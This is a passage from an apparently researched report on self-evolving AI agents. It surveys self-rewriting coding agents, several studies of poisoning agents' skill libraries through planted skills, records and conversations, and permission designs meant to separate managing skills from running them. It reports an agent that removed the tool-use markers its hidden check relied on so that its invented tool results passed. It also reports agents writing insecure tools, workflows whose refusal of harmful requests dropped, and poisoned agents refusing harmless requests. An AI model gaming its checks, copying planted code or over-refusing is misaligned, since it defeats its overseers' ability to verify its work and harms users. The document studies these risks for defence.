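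Such skills call for few changes to skill files that Hermes Agent doesn't already make by default. But they also target scheduled jobs, which determine when code runs, and configuration, which can include the permission rules meant to limit that code.

### Agents that rewrite their own program

A skill changes what the model reads but not the harness, which is the program around the model. Some research systems let an agent rewrite the harness too. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes one, Live-SWE-agent, that changes its own tools while working on a task. Most of the measured results come from a family of systems that make changes between tasks and test each new version.

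*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a simple coding agent as the only entry in its archive. At each step, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code. If the copy runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive with its benchmark score. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it uses tests instead of proof.

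After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the real Python project problems in SWE-bench, up from 20%. Its improvements included a more precise file editor and a way of making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 19% to 59.5%.

The archive was important. A bad version in it leaves its parent intact, but when Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, one poor edit made later improvements harder. Ordinary skill revision is closer to keeping only the latest version, because an edited skill immediately replaces the old one and the next session runs it.

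The agent in the 2025 system could not edit the hand-written procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the editing agent better evidence, such as a comparison with another agent's attempt at the same task.

| System | Editable | Fixed | Measured gains |
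| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's Python code, including its tools and workflow | The models, the archive rules, the choice of parents and the instruction procedure | SWE-bench 20% to 50%; Polyglot, a coding test in several languages, 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure that proposes and makes edits | The models, tests and number of steps, and in the main experiments the choice of parents | Polyglot 8.4% to 26.7%; predicting whether conferences accept papers, 0% to 71% |
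| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The model and the search procedure | On 60 tasks from each benchmark, SWE-bench 68.3% to 78.3% and Polyglot 50.8% to 93.2% |

The gains aren't comparable across rows because the systems used different models and starting agents. The 0% in the second row is also misleading because the first hyperagent didn't produce answers in the required format, so part of its improvement was learning to do that. A version of the 2025 system that researchers had customised by hand reached 59% on the same task, and the difference from 71% wasn't statistically significant.

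The editable procedure got a better test when Zhang and colleagues moved it to a new subject. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics, froze their editing procedures, and had them improve an agent for grading mathematics. The grading agent's median score rose from 0% to 63% in 50 steps, while the original procedure produced no median gain. The hyperagents had built part of the self-evolving loop themselves by writing tools for tracking performance and a persistent memory that later versions consulted before making edits.

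The fixed parts matter for safety as well as for fair comparison. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers tried to stop a model from inventing the results of tools it hadn't used. Their hidden checking function relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a tool. One version of the agent got a perfect score after two edits by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The invented results continued, but the check could no longer detect them. The agent couldn't edit the checking function, but it could still affect its result by editing the code the function depended on.

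Hyperagents kept the evaluator outside the editable program, partly to prevent this sort of gaming. All three research teams also ran their agents in isolated environments. Liu and colleagues cut off network access and made the host's files read-only. They warn that an erroneous or hostile self-edit can persist in later versions. By contrast, an ordinary installation of Hermes Agent has web access and revises its skills in place, on the machine where its user works.

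## Can an agent's own learning put harmful code into its skill library?

In experiments in 2026, several research teams got self-evolving agents to write harmful skills and store them for later use. The attacker only supplied material that the agents learned from, such as a skill published in a shared library or records of earlier tasks. The danger is harder to judge because the studies count success at different points. A harmful skill may count when the agent stores it, when the agent selects it for a later task, or only when it leads to a harmful action or answer, and some studies measure more than one of these.

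*Practice Makes Unsafe* describes a test that records all three outcomes. The test has 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. In each episode, nine tasks ask for something harmful, nine are related but harmless, and the last three are harmless tasks in a new session. The test software wipes everything between tasks except the skill library, so any harm that learning adds in the new session must come from a stored skill. For example, a user might ask the agent to write a setup script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sets up the same leak.

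The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, including Hermes Agent's built-in review, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 stored unsafe skills, but only 15 carried harm into the new session. Measuring harm alone would have missed the unsafe skills still in the other six combinations' libraries. The agent OpenClaw retrieved an unsafe skill in 35.3% of new-session tasks, and 21.3% of new-session tasks ended in harm.

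The same researchers had a second model mark unsafe passages in each new skill for deletion, and retired skills that were linked to harm in later tasks. This cut harm on OpenClaw to 4.0%, but the skills also became less useful in the new session. A version that first tested each repaired skill on harmless tasks kept nearly all of the usefulness and still cut harm by 16 percentage points.

### Copying code from a retrieved skill

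Many self-evolving coding agents write new skills by imitating ones they retrieve, so they may copy any harmful code those skills contain. Wu and colleagues built an attack called EvoMal that exploits this. The attacker publishes a few skills in a shared library, without knowing anything about the agent's model, prompt or tasks. The agent can copy the harmful code just by reading a published skill while writing its own, even if it never runs the published one.

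A skill in this study is a piece of executable code, not a folder of instructions with a SKILL.md file. The researchers put eight harmful skills into a library with 232 ordinary ones and gave agents 153 programming tasks, selected by keyword as likely to need software tools. For each task, the agent saw the five skills that matched best and had to write a reusable tool. The researchers presented the harmful code in the planted skills as a necessary part of the file.

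| Model | Tasks in which the agent stored a harmful copy | Rate five rounds after removal of the planted skills, relative to the first round |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 1.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5% | 1.19 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 37.3% | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 0.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 0.02 |

The rates in the second column range from 20.3% to 41.8%. A control without the harmful code or its packaging still showed some copying, so the net effect of the attack was 18 to 32 percentage points. Retrieval didn't depend on the model, so every model was shown a harmful skill in 78.4% of the tasks. When shown one, the rate of copying ranged from about a quarter of the time for GPT-OSS to just over half for DeepSeek.

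The packaging made copying more likely, but DeepSeek also copied harmful code without it in 17 of the 153 tasks (11.1%). This suggests that imitation alone can spread harmful code, although the figure comes from only one model.

In EvoMal's tests, nearly every stored harmful copy also ran during the task and contacted the researchers' test server, though the tests used a sandbox with fake credentials.

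The set-up favoured copying, because the agent had to write a tool for every task and couldn't run an existing one. The choice of tasks also raised the rates; over all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek's rate was only 25.8%. But an attacker can do better by targeting one kind of task. When the researchers rewrote only the planted skills' names and descriptions to suit a family of 15 tasks, Qwen's rate reached 86.7%. The attack also worked at similar rates in two widely used coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code.

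### After someone removes the planted skills

Wu and colleagues next tested whether the harmful code could persist without the attacker's files. They removed the planted skills after the first round, and in each round they replaced half of the remaining library with skills the agent had just written. Five rounds later, Qwen was storing harmful copies in 68% of tasks. DeepSeek, which had copied most readily at the start, had almost stopped.

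The researchers explain the difference with a formula from the study of epidemics. On average, each infected skill leads to

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

infected skills in the next round. Here $c$ is the chance that the agent copies the harmful part when it sees the skill, $q$ is the number of tasks in a round that retrieve the skill, and $\phi$ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. Suppose four tasks retrieve an infected skill, the agent copies it half the time, and 60% of new skills stay. Then $\rho$ is 1.2 and the infection grows. If only two tasks retrieve it, $\rho$ is 0.6 and the infection dies out.

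The formula explains the results better than it predicts them. None of the 765 tasks in the later rounds retrieved an infected skill written by DeepSeek, even though its first-round measurements gave a $\rho$ of 5.5, which should have meant rapid spread. DeepSeek had written these skills for specific tasks, and other skills in the library seem to have crowded them out. The researchers had measured $q$ by adding one skill at a time to the original library, where each faced much less competition. Qwen wrote more general tools that kept matching new tasks.

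Deleting the downloaded skill may not be enough to clean up after such an attack. Someone also has to search the skills the agent wrote, which have different names. A blocklist of all the planted skills' names caught none of the 275 copies the researchers checked.

### A warning and a quarantine

Wu and colleagues propose two defences. The simpler one is a short warning in the system prompt that tells the agent to write only what the task needs and not to trust claims in retrieved code that some part is mandatory. With the warning, the rate fell to 1.8% or less for all six models, and none of the harmful code ran. The highest rate in any variation of the attack was 6.7%, or one task out of 15. Agents completed about as many tasks as before.

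The warning has to be specific. With only general advice to be careful, DeepSeek's rate was still about 31%, compared with 41.8% with no warning. The specific warning held up against several attacks rewritten to get around it, but the researchers didn't test an attacker who had its exact text and optimised against it. The warning is also only an instruction to the model, and the harness doesn't enforce it.

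The other defence is such a rule. The harness retrieves only skills that a trusted curator has signed and entered in a log, and everything the agent writes goes into a quarantine that the agent can't retrieve from. Wu and colleagues prove that the agent's harmful copies then can't spread from task to task unless a signature is forged, which has negligible probability. The proof assumes that the agent can't get the signing key or persuade the curator to sign its skills, and that quarantined text can't reach the model in some other way.

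The quarantine doesn't stop a new copy of a harmful skill from running in the task that produced it. It also makes a self-evolving agent much less useful, because the agent can't reuse its own skills until someone has reviewed them. If a curator releases them, safety depends on how many harmful ones the curator signs by mistake.

Blocking storage isn't enough. The researchers tried another filter, which rejected skills that matched a known harmful pattern when the agent tried to save them. It kept every infected skill out of the library, but the agent had already run its new code by then, and in 49 of the 153 tasks the harmful part had reached the test server.

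### Skills made from poisoned records

If an agent learns skills from records of past tasks, an attacker could plant a harmful record instead of publishing a skill. The record might enter through a shared log or a web page that the agent read while working. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) prepared 65 records in which a harmful action looked like a normal part of the job. They fed the records to SkillX, a system that turns task records into skills. A language model used as a judge flagged 98.5% of the records but only 11.4% of the resulting skills.

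This drop probably overstates how well the process hides harm. The judge flagged 64 of the 65 records and 30 of the 264 skills produced from them, but some of the skills it passed may contain only the harmless parts of a record. A second system, Anything2Skill, allows a fairer comparison because it produced roughly one skill per usable record. Its rate still fell from 100% to 44.4%, though it produced skills from only 27 of the 65 records.

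Harmless-sounding names and documentation are part of the reason harmful skills go undetected. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when given only their content and 10.0% when also given their names and documentation.

Ying and colleagues also deleted the original records to see whether the skills still had an effect. In a test with 25 tasks, the attack succeeded through a skill in ten tasks before the deletion and in eight afterwards, which the paper reports as 80% persistence. Putting the poisoned record directly in the agent's context succeeded in 17 tasks, but that attack depends on the record still being there.

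These tests counted a success when the system selected a skill that the judge or a pattern search recognised as harmful. No agent carried out the action, and the results give little information about harmful skills that both methods missed. In a larger test, SkillX selected a recognisably harmful skill for 56.2% of 32 attack tasks and for 20% of 15 harmless ones. However, 305 of the 356 skills in that library came from poisoned records, a far higher share than in the EvoMal experiments.

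### When does a record become a rule?

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, break this kind of attack, which they call PoisonedEvolution, into three conditions:

- *Inclusion*: the attacker's record gets past any filters and reaches the model that writes skills.
- *Attribution*: the model decides that the harmful behaviour helps to explain the task's outcome and is worth repeating.
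- *Realization*: the behaviour survives summarising and merging, and appears in the finished skill.

Suppose a few records of the weekly sales report include an upload to an outside website. The attack fails the first condition if a filter discards the records, the second if the model treats the upload as an accident, and the third if the merged skill only saves the report.

The researchers tested the attack on SkillClaw, which collects records from many users and shares the resulting skills among them. When the attacker supplied three of the 30 records, the harmful behaviour appeared in the finished skill in 546 of 600 trials across six models. On Trace2Skill, which analyses successful and failed tasks separately before merging the lessons, it appeared in 369 of 600.

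Repetition and attribution both made a big difference. One harmful record in a batch of 30 changed the skill in 5 of 25 trials, two changed it in 21, and three changed it in all 25. The behaviour got into the skill in all 25 trials when the records gave it as the reason the task succeeded, but in only 8 of 25 when they mentioned it without connecting it to the result. This is awkward for designers, because a learning agent is supposed to ignore accidents and remember what repeatedly works.

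Some behaviours also get into one system's skills more often than another's. Advice to switch off safety checks got into skills in 146 of 150 trials on SkillClaw but only 28 of 150 on Trace2Skill. The Trace2Skill trials used records of failed tasks, from which the system tries to learn what was missing, and having too many safety checks is rarely a convincing reason for a spreadsheet task to fail.

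Chen and colleagues measured only whether the attack code entered the skill library. They used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous actions and never ran them. They also left off two optional SkillClaw features that might have stopped some of the attacks: a judge of record quality and a check before publication.

A trial defence required each new rule to have support from at least three users and three distinct groups of records. It blocked all 25 single-source attacks and accepted the one varied set of genuine records tested. An attacker with several accounts might still get past it.

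### Poisoning with successful tasks

*SKILLPOISON* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only records of tasks the agent completed correctly, so filters that look for harmful records have nothing obvious to find. The attacker chooses which records the agent learns from and adds notes crediting the tasks' success to a particular behaviour. The behaviour was right for those tasks, but the agent learns to use it too widely.

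In the sales example, deleting empty rows is correct if they are just blank lines in the spreadsheet. A skill that always deletes them will also drop a region whose figures haven't arrived yet. The skill would be wrong even if every record the agent learned from was accurate.

The attack's highest success rate was 95.71%, with Trace2Skill on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The agent's accuracy fell from 78.57% to 3.81%. With another system, AutoSkill, the success rate on the same test was 17.86%. On data-science programming, it was 30.56% with AutoSkill and 36.64% with Trace2Skill. In all these cases, the attacks caused wrong answers but didn't give anyone access to data or tools.

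Zhang and colleagues also reran SkillJack and PoisonedEvolution on AutoSkill and Trace2Skill. Only three of 36 attempts put the complete harmful behaviour into a skill. All nine PoisonedEvolution attempts on Trace2Skill failed, although Chen and colleagues had reported a 61.5% success rate for the same attack on that system. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, however, the two attacks had success rates of 84% and 94% on Trace2Skill, as measured by the sentence test. Success rates evidently depend heavily on the model, the behaviour and the definition of success, so none of these figures is a good estimate of how often an attack would work on a deployed agent.

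### Skills taught in conversation

*EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that feeds agents invented conversations in which an assistant has given harmful help and the user wants it kept as a skill. With AutoSkill and the model GPT-4o-mini, the simplest form of the attack created a harmful skill within four attempts in 51.6% of cases.

The researchers then sent the agents innocent-looking requests that resembled the stored skills. The share of harmful replies rose from 6.5% to 19.2% with AutoSkill and from 5.5% to 32.5% with Voyager, the Minecraft agent's design. With a third system, ExpeL, it rose less, from 8.8% to 15.2%, but refusals rose from 16.2% to 51.0%. Poisoning can therefore also make an agent refuse requests it would otherwise have answered.

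How readily a model stored harmful skills was a poor guide to how often it gave harmful replies later. Of the models tested with AutoSkill, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most resistant to storing harmful skills, but it had the highest rate of harmful replies afterwards, at 29.6%. Two warnings in the system prompt reduced harmful replies but did not stop the agent from storing the skills. An agent with such a warning could look safer while its library still contained harmful skills, and the harmful replies could return if someone changed the prompt.

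An attacker who only wants harmful text has easier methods. In the same study, a standard jailbreak, which tries to bypass the model's safety training with prompts, produced harmful replies in 33.6% of cases. The main advantage of a stored skill for an attacker is that it can affect later conversations.

### Does the attacker gain permissions?

Most of these experiments show only persistence or an indirect form of privilege escalation.

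| Study | What the attacker could do at the start | Furthest outcome measured | What the attacker gained |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Wu and colleagues | Publish skills in a shared library | Harmful code ran in a sandbox | Use of the agent's permissions, and persistence |
| Chen and colleagues | Add records to a shared pool | The system stored a harmful skill | Influence over a skill without a management right |
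| Ying and colleagues | Get records into the agent's learning material | The system selected a harmful skill | The same influence, and persistence |
| Zhang and colleagues | Choose and annotate successful records | The agent gave wrong answers | The same influence, and persistence |
| Kim and colleagues | Supply conversations | The agent gave harmful replies | Persistence |
| *Practice Makes Unsafe* | Set nine of the 21 tasks | The agent did harm in a new session | Persistence |

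EvoMal is the clearest case of a gain in permissions, because someone who could only publish a skill got code to run with the agent's permissions. An ordinary malicious download can do the same if the agent runs it, but copying also means the code can end up in skills with new names and outlast the original.

A contributor to SkillClaw's pool of shared records has no right to edit skills, but the learning system does, and it can write what the contributor wants. This makes the learning system a confused deputy. In a calculation of effective authority, the set of components that someone can write, $W(p)$, should therefore include any skill whose learning material they can influence. If an agent learns from web pages, people who write those pages could count as able to write its skills.

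None of the six experiments compared sessions with different permissions, so they don't directly show the escalation in the earlier example, where a skill that reads web pages gains access to customer records by changing another skill. The escalation would very likely work if both sessions used the same library. SkillClaw comes closest to that situation because it passes skills to other users' agents, but Chen and colleagues stopped before any agent used them.

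### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also write a bad skill by itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to create a tool, such as one for unpacking file archives. In the second, the agent could reuse that tool where a careless design would be dangerous, such as on an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

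Across 25 pairs and eight models, a judge model rated the agent's behaviour in the second task unsafe 65.5% of the time on average. This total includes the 34.5% of cases where the tool itself was insecure and the 31% where the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, so scanning new tools would have caught only about half of the unsafe cases. Shao and colleagues chose each pair to expose a known type of weakness, so these rates don't apply to everyday tools. They also don't measure how much of the danger came from reuse, since an agent writing fresh code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

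One of their examples involves no hostile input. An agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used the same tool on medical data, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The tool had worked properly on customer data and would have passed a test on that data.

Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. This does require an attacker, but the attacker only has to publish the code. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When told to assess a project's safety first, that model refused 69.0% of the time.

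*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later survey, repeats these results without enough context. It cites rates of over 76% for creating and reusing insecure tools and about 93% for failing to reject malicious ones, but the first is the result for the worst model, GPT-4o, and the second is for the best model. The survey also calls the acquisition of tools "effectively irreversible" because agents keep reusing what they have stored. That is too strong for a system like Hermes Agent, whose ledger lets users undo individual edits, though users may not notice that a tool is insecure if it works normally until it receives the wrong input.

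Workflows can become less safe as well. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to improve a coding workflow over 20 rounds, judging it only by how well it solved programming problems. The winning version made three attempts at each problem and combined them. It refused 5.6% of harmful coding requests, down from 36.3% for the original. The step that combined the attempts tended to favour the most detailed answer, even if that was also the most harmful.

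Learning only from harmless tasks can have a similar effect. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up notes from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven complied more often than before on all three safety tests. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. The agents saved written notes rather than code. Because the final requests were themselves harmful, the study shows that learning made the agents easier to misuse, but not that they began to cause harm unprompted.

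In a second experiment, GPT-4o complied with 51% of the harmful web requests when it had its notes, but with only 38% when the researchers replaced them with extra instructions of the same length, so a longer prompt didn't explain the change. The notes mostly described how to get things done and rarely when to stop. A minority of the new failures were less worrying, because the agent had learned the correct output format from its notes and could now complete harmful tasks that it had previously failed to complete correctly.

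Zhao and colleagues also tried letting agents learn from their own refusals of harmful requests. This reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents began to refuse harmless requests too.

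## How can managing skills be separated from running them?

In most of those experiments, a system that learned from untrusted material could also write to the skill library. A designer can prevent this by limiting who can manage skills. The designer can withhold that permission from most skills, have one agent manage skills while another does the work, or require human approval before an agent changes a skill.

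### A permission for managing skills

AlexClaw is a small open-source agent that, according to AlexClaw's *Security Overview*, serves a single user on that user's own infrastructure. Its skills are modules of program code, and each includes a list of the permissions it needs. The harness refuses requests for anything else. AlexClaw's *Dynamic Skill Sandbox* explains that a skill needs the permission `skill_manage` to modify other skills and `workflow_manage` to modify workflows. (Hermes Agent's tool for editing skills has the same name as the first of these, but its agent can use the tool by default.)

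Two permissions are useful because rearranging a workflow is usually less dangerous than rewriting the skills in it. A scheduling assistant, for example, could have only `workflow_manage`.

The weak point is that a skill's author writes its permission list and can add `skill_manage` to let the skill edit other skills. AlexClaw relies on the person who loads the skill to object, so loading, reloading or unloading a skill requires a second authentication factor, a one-time code that goes through the user's Telegram or Discord chat. Changing a file on disk doesn't affect the running system until someone reloads the skill, so an agent that has followed a hostile instruction can't complete the change without getting the code. But entering the code only shows that the user agreed to load something, and a busy user may well enter it without reading the new version.

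AlexClaw's *Dynamic Hot-Loading* explains that the harness doesn't require a code to load stored skills at startup. It first checks each file against a checksum, a short fingerprint that it saved when the user last loaded the skill. If an approved skill's file has changed since then, the harness skips it and alerts the user. The documentation is less clear about whether new files need a code. It describes placing a file in the skills folder and restarting as a way to install a skill, but also lists placing a file there among the actions that need a code. This matters if any skill can write to the folder, because the harness has no saved checksum to compare a new file against.

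AlexClaw also acknowledges that its permissions can't confine hostile code. The platform it runs on doesn't isolate modules from each other, so "a determined module could call any function". Withholding the `skill_manage` permission stops a skill from making changes through the harness, but not necessarily from bypassing the harness. A skill that does so could presumably bypass the second factor too. AlexClaw considers this acceptable because its one user controls what code gets loaded. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a shared system or to an agent that continually writes its own skills.

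### One agent writes and another runs

ChatBotKit, which provides a platform for building chatbots, gives two agents different rights over skills. In an earlier template, one agent could create, read and run skills in the same storage space. The company warns that such an agent could alter its own skills mid-conversation, by accident or through prompt injection. In the replacement, described in ChatBotKit's *Skill Architect and Runner*, the Skill Architect writes, tests and maintains the skills in a library. The Task Runner can list and read those skills, but it runs commands and writes files only in a separate workspace.

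ChatBotKit claims that no prompt injection or user instruction can make the Runner modify its skills. This is true if the platform enforces the read-only access, regardless of the model's judgement. A hostile web page can still make the Runner misuse its own workspace, but the Runner has no tool for writing the page's instructions into the library.

The company also calls the skills "tamper-proof", which doesn't follow. The Architect writes the skills that users ask for, and the template includes no step for anyone else to approve them. Anyone who can talk to the Architect therefore has something close to a management right. If the same people use both agents, the template separates the rights between agents but not between people.

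The Architect can also pick up instructions from material it reads. ChatBotKit suggests that users first request a skill that fetches and summarises the latest stories from Hacker News, where anyone can post links. The Architect is supposed to test each skill before publishing it, and testing this one would put text by strangers into the context of the only agent that can rewrite every skill in the library. A skill that reads incoming email or support tickets would raise the same problem, with much longer texts.

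The Architect also runs tests from a shell that works inside the library, so a script under test could overwrite other skills even if the model never edits them directly. Running tests on a disposable copy of the library would avoid this with fairly little overhead.

The Architect's effective authority includes everything the Runner can do, because the Architect can write every skill the Runner uses. The template therefore still has a powerful agent, but that agent works less often, which makes it easier to restrict what it reads and review what it writes. ChatBotKit suggests using a slower, more capable model for the Architect, which may help with both careless mistakes and injected instructions. An operator who lets the Architect browse the web and take requests from everyone loses most of the benefit of separating the two agents.

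The boundary also needs to cover everything a skill runs. If a skill in the library tells the Runner to use a script that an earlier task left in the workspace, the Runner can change what the skill does by changing the script. An audit of the library would find nothing, because the skill's text would be the same. Audits are also weaker in this template because the version numbers are text that the Architect adds by convention. A misled Architect could change a skill without changing its number, so the operator needs a history that the Architect can't edit.

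The Runner finds out when a skill fails on a real task, but it can't save the lesson. An operator could let it send notes to the Architect, but those notes might contain text from a hostile page. An Architect that trusted them would become a confused deputy, much like the shared learning systems in the poisoning experiments. A person could pass the notes on instead, but would have to read them.

### Changes through a person or a release process

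GitHub's agentic workflows go further by running the agent with minimal, read-only permissions and leaving any writes to the repository to separate jobs that start after the agent has finished. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the company also wanted these agents to have no access to secrets. On its ordinary automation machines, every process can see the tokens and keys stored there, which is an example of ambient authority.

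The jobs that write code apply their own rules. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, they refuse by default any patch that changes the agent's instruction files, the repository's security configuration (which includes its workflows) or the files that list its software dependencies. An operator can choose one of two other settings:

- The job can open an issue, which is an item for discussion, and leave a person to apply or reject the patch.
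- The job can accept all such changes. GitHub recommends this only for workflows whose purpose is to manage those files.

An operator can also name the only files that a workflow may change. A change to a protected file must then satisfy both rules. The operator can therefore let one workflow maintain only one instruction file, a far narrower permission than Hermes Agent's ability to edit any skill.

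The default protection has a gap when people use several agents. GitHub automatically protects Claude's folder when Claude runs the workflow, but not when Copilot, GitHub's own agent and the default, runs it. A Copilot workflow could therefore propose a change to a skill that colleagues' Claude agents will load, and this check wouldn't be triggered. A reviewer can still catch the change if it arrives as a pull request.

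This process works only if whoever proposes a change can't also approve it. On GitHub, a user could have an automated job approve a change that no other person had reviewed. In January 2022, GitHub introduced a setting that let organisations stop automation from approving pull requests, and that May it extended the setting to stop automation from creating them too (GitHub, 2022). Skills carry the same risk if a user can ask one agent to propose a change and a second agent to accept it.

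Hermes Agent has a lighter version of this design, an optional step in which a person approves the agent's writes to the skill library. That person is usually the one who started the task, and may be more interested in finishing it than in reading a revised skill.

### How Kubernetes limits what users can grant

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, strictly limits how permissions are handed out. A *role* is a list of permissions, and a *binding* gives that role to a user or to a *service account*, the identity under which a program runs. Administrators often want others to manage some roles and bindings, but anyone who could write roles freely could write one that allowed everything.

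Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* sets out how the system prevents this:

| Action | What the user needs | Explicit exception |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Create or change a role | Every permission in the role, over at least the same part of the system | The `escalate` permission |
| Create or change a binding | Every permission in the role that the binding grants, over at least the same part of the system | The `bind` permission |

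A user who can't list passwords and other secrets across the whole system also can't write a role that allows it, or bind anyone to an existing role that does. Without the rule on bindings, the user could get around the rule on roles by binding themselves to the administrator's role.

Exceptions can be narrow. In one of the manual's examples, the exception lets a user give colleagues any of three named roles, and no others, in a single part of the system. Kubernetes also provides a built-in super-user credential for creating the first roles, so a very powerful management right still exists, but few people need to hold it.

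The rule covers permission lists but not the programs that use them. The Kubernetes documentation strongly discourages giving every service account super-user access, and warns that anyone able to create a *pod*, the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs, would then have full access to the system. They wouldn't have to change a role or a binding, because their program would run under an account that already had that access. This is essentially the same as the `PassRole` problem in AWS, and it is more relevant to skills than the rule about permission lists.

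### How GitHub separates workflow files from other files

GitHub requires apps to have separate permission to change workflow files, which define automated jobs. An app needs the "Contents" permission to edit a repository's files over Git, but a separate "Workflows" permission covers workflow files. Apps that use OAuth, a standard way for users to authorise software to act for them, likewise need a separate `workflow` scope to add or update these files. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* gives probably the best reason for this, which is that a workflow file can expose a job's token, and that token may have different permissions from the app's. An app that could edit workflows with its ordinary write access might gain those permissions too.

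An exception covers workflow files that already exist, with the same path and contents, on another branch of the repository. This is convenient when people copy or merge branches, and it doesn't let an app introduce new instructions. But an app could bring back an outdated version that someone had replaced for good reason, if that version is still on another branch. A permission for skills that covered only new text would leave a similar opening, because choosing which version is active is also part of managing skills.

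GitHub also limits what a running job can trigger. It gives each job a token that is restricted to the repository and expires when the job finishes, if not sooner. If the job uses this token to push code, GitHub doesn't start the workflows that normally run after a push. The token can trigger workflows only through `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, two kinds of event meant for starting workflows on request.

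GitHub says the limit is meant to prevent accidental loops, but it also has some security value. It stops a more powerful job from immediately running a script that another job has changed. The delay may be short, because the changed script is still there when a person next pushes code and starts the more powerful job. A similar limit on an agent that edits skills would delay the escalation but not prevent it.

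Blocking automatic runs also meant that pull requests from GitHub's automation account skipped the usual tests, so people could accidentally merge untested changes. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) announced a compromise in June that lets the workflows run once a user with write access approves. Approval is required because generated code might otherwise start workflows that can reach sensitive information. A system for proposing skills would face the same trade-off, and could reduce the risk by testing proposals without production credentials.

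### A limit on new skills, and why it misses edits

The Kubernetes rule suggests a general one for skills, which security engineers would call a rule against amplification: a creator can't give a new skill more than the creator holds. If $c$ creates a skill $s$, the harness requires

$$P(s) \subseteq P(c)$$

where $P$ is again the set of permissions a component runs with. The new skill also can't have write access to any existing component that its creator couldn't write. Anything $s$ can bring about, directly or through other skills, $c$ could then already bring about without it. In the company with three skills, A can create as many skills as it likes for reading web pages and writing workspace files, but none of them can read customer records.

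Now suppose A can edit B's instructions. An edit creates no new skill and doesn't change B's permissions, so the check on new skills doesn't block it, but A now controls what happens to the customer records.

The rule therefore has to apply to editors as well. If $e$ can edit an existing skill $q$, whether its instructions, its scripts or its permissions, the harness should require

$$P(q) \subseteq P(e)$$

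If this holds for every write permission in the system, no component can gain a permission by editing, even through a chain of edits, because each skill in the chain has at most the permissions of the one before it. The earlier objection, that changing a skill adds no power, was correct under this same condition, but now the harness enforces it. Kubernetes applies its own test to both new and existing roles, but a role contains only permissions, while a skill also contains instructions, which are what A changed.

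Under the extended rule, A can't edit B or C, and B and C can't edit each other. But the rule also requires a person who only wants to correct C's wording to have permission to deploy software, so a company might end up giving its technical writers far too much access. One possible solution, based on Kubernetes' `escalate` permission, is to name a few trusted maintainers as explicit exceptions.

A harness could also accept A's edit to B but run the new version only with permissions that A and B share. They share none, so the edited skill couldn't read records or send email until somebody with those permissions approved it. This would protect the records, but A could stop the company's renewal reminders at any time by editing B. Keeping the old version of B running until the new one is approved would prevent that too.

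All of this assumes that each skill has its own permissions. By default, a skill in Claude Code uses the permissions of the session that loads it, so a new skill has no fixed $P(s)$ to compare with its creator's. The harness would have to consider every session that might load the skill, including a colleague's. The simplest remedy is to store the new skill where only sessions with no more permissions than the creator's can find it. The harness should also treat a new skill as an edit if it overrides an existing skill with the same name.

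### What the designs cost in lost learning

| Who can manage skills | What this blocks | What it leaves open | Effect on learning |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Skills with a special permission, as in AlexClaw | Changes requested by other skills | Misuse by skills that have the permission, and code that bypasses the harness | An agent with the permission can still draft lessons, but the user must confirm each load |
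| A separate agent, as in ChatBotKit's template | Changes by the agent that does the tasks | Requests and material that mislead the writing agent | The agent that meets the problems can't save the solutions |
| A person or a release process, as in GitHub's default for protected files | Changes that nobody has accepted | Careless approval, and mistakes by people with write access | Lessons have to wait for someone to review them |

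The last column is hard to quantify. On repeated puzzles, Hermes Agent gained nothing measurable from its own stored notes, but it gained a good deal from curated skills and tools on investment tasks. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a company can keep much of the benefit of skills without letting agents write them unsupervised. The loss is probably larger for an agent that works in unusual conditions, where nobody has written a good skill yet.

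Review also takes time. In the simulated shop, Hermes Agent revised some skills so often that a person who had to approve each revision would probably have stopped reading them. Reviewing one combined change at the end of the week seems more realistic, though the agent would work without the improvements until then.

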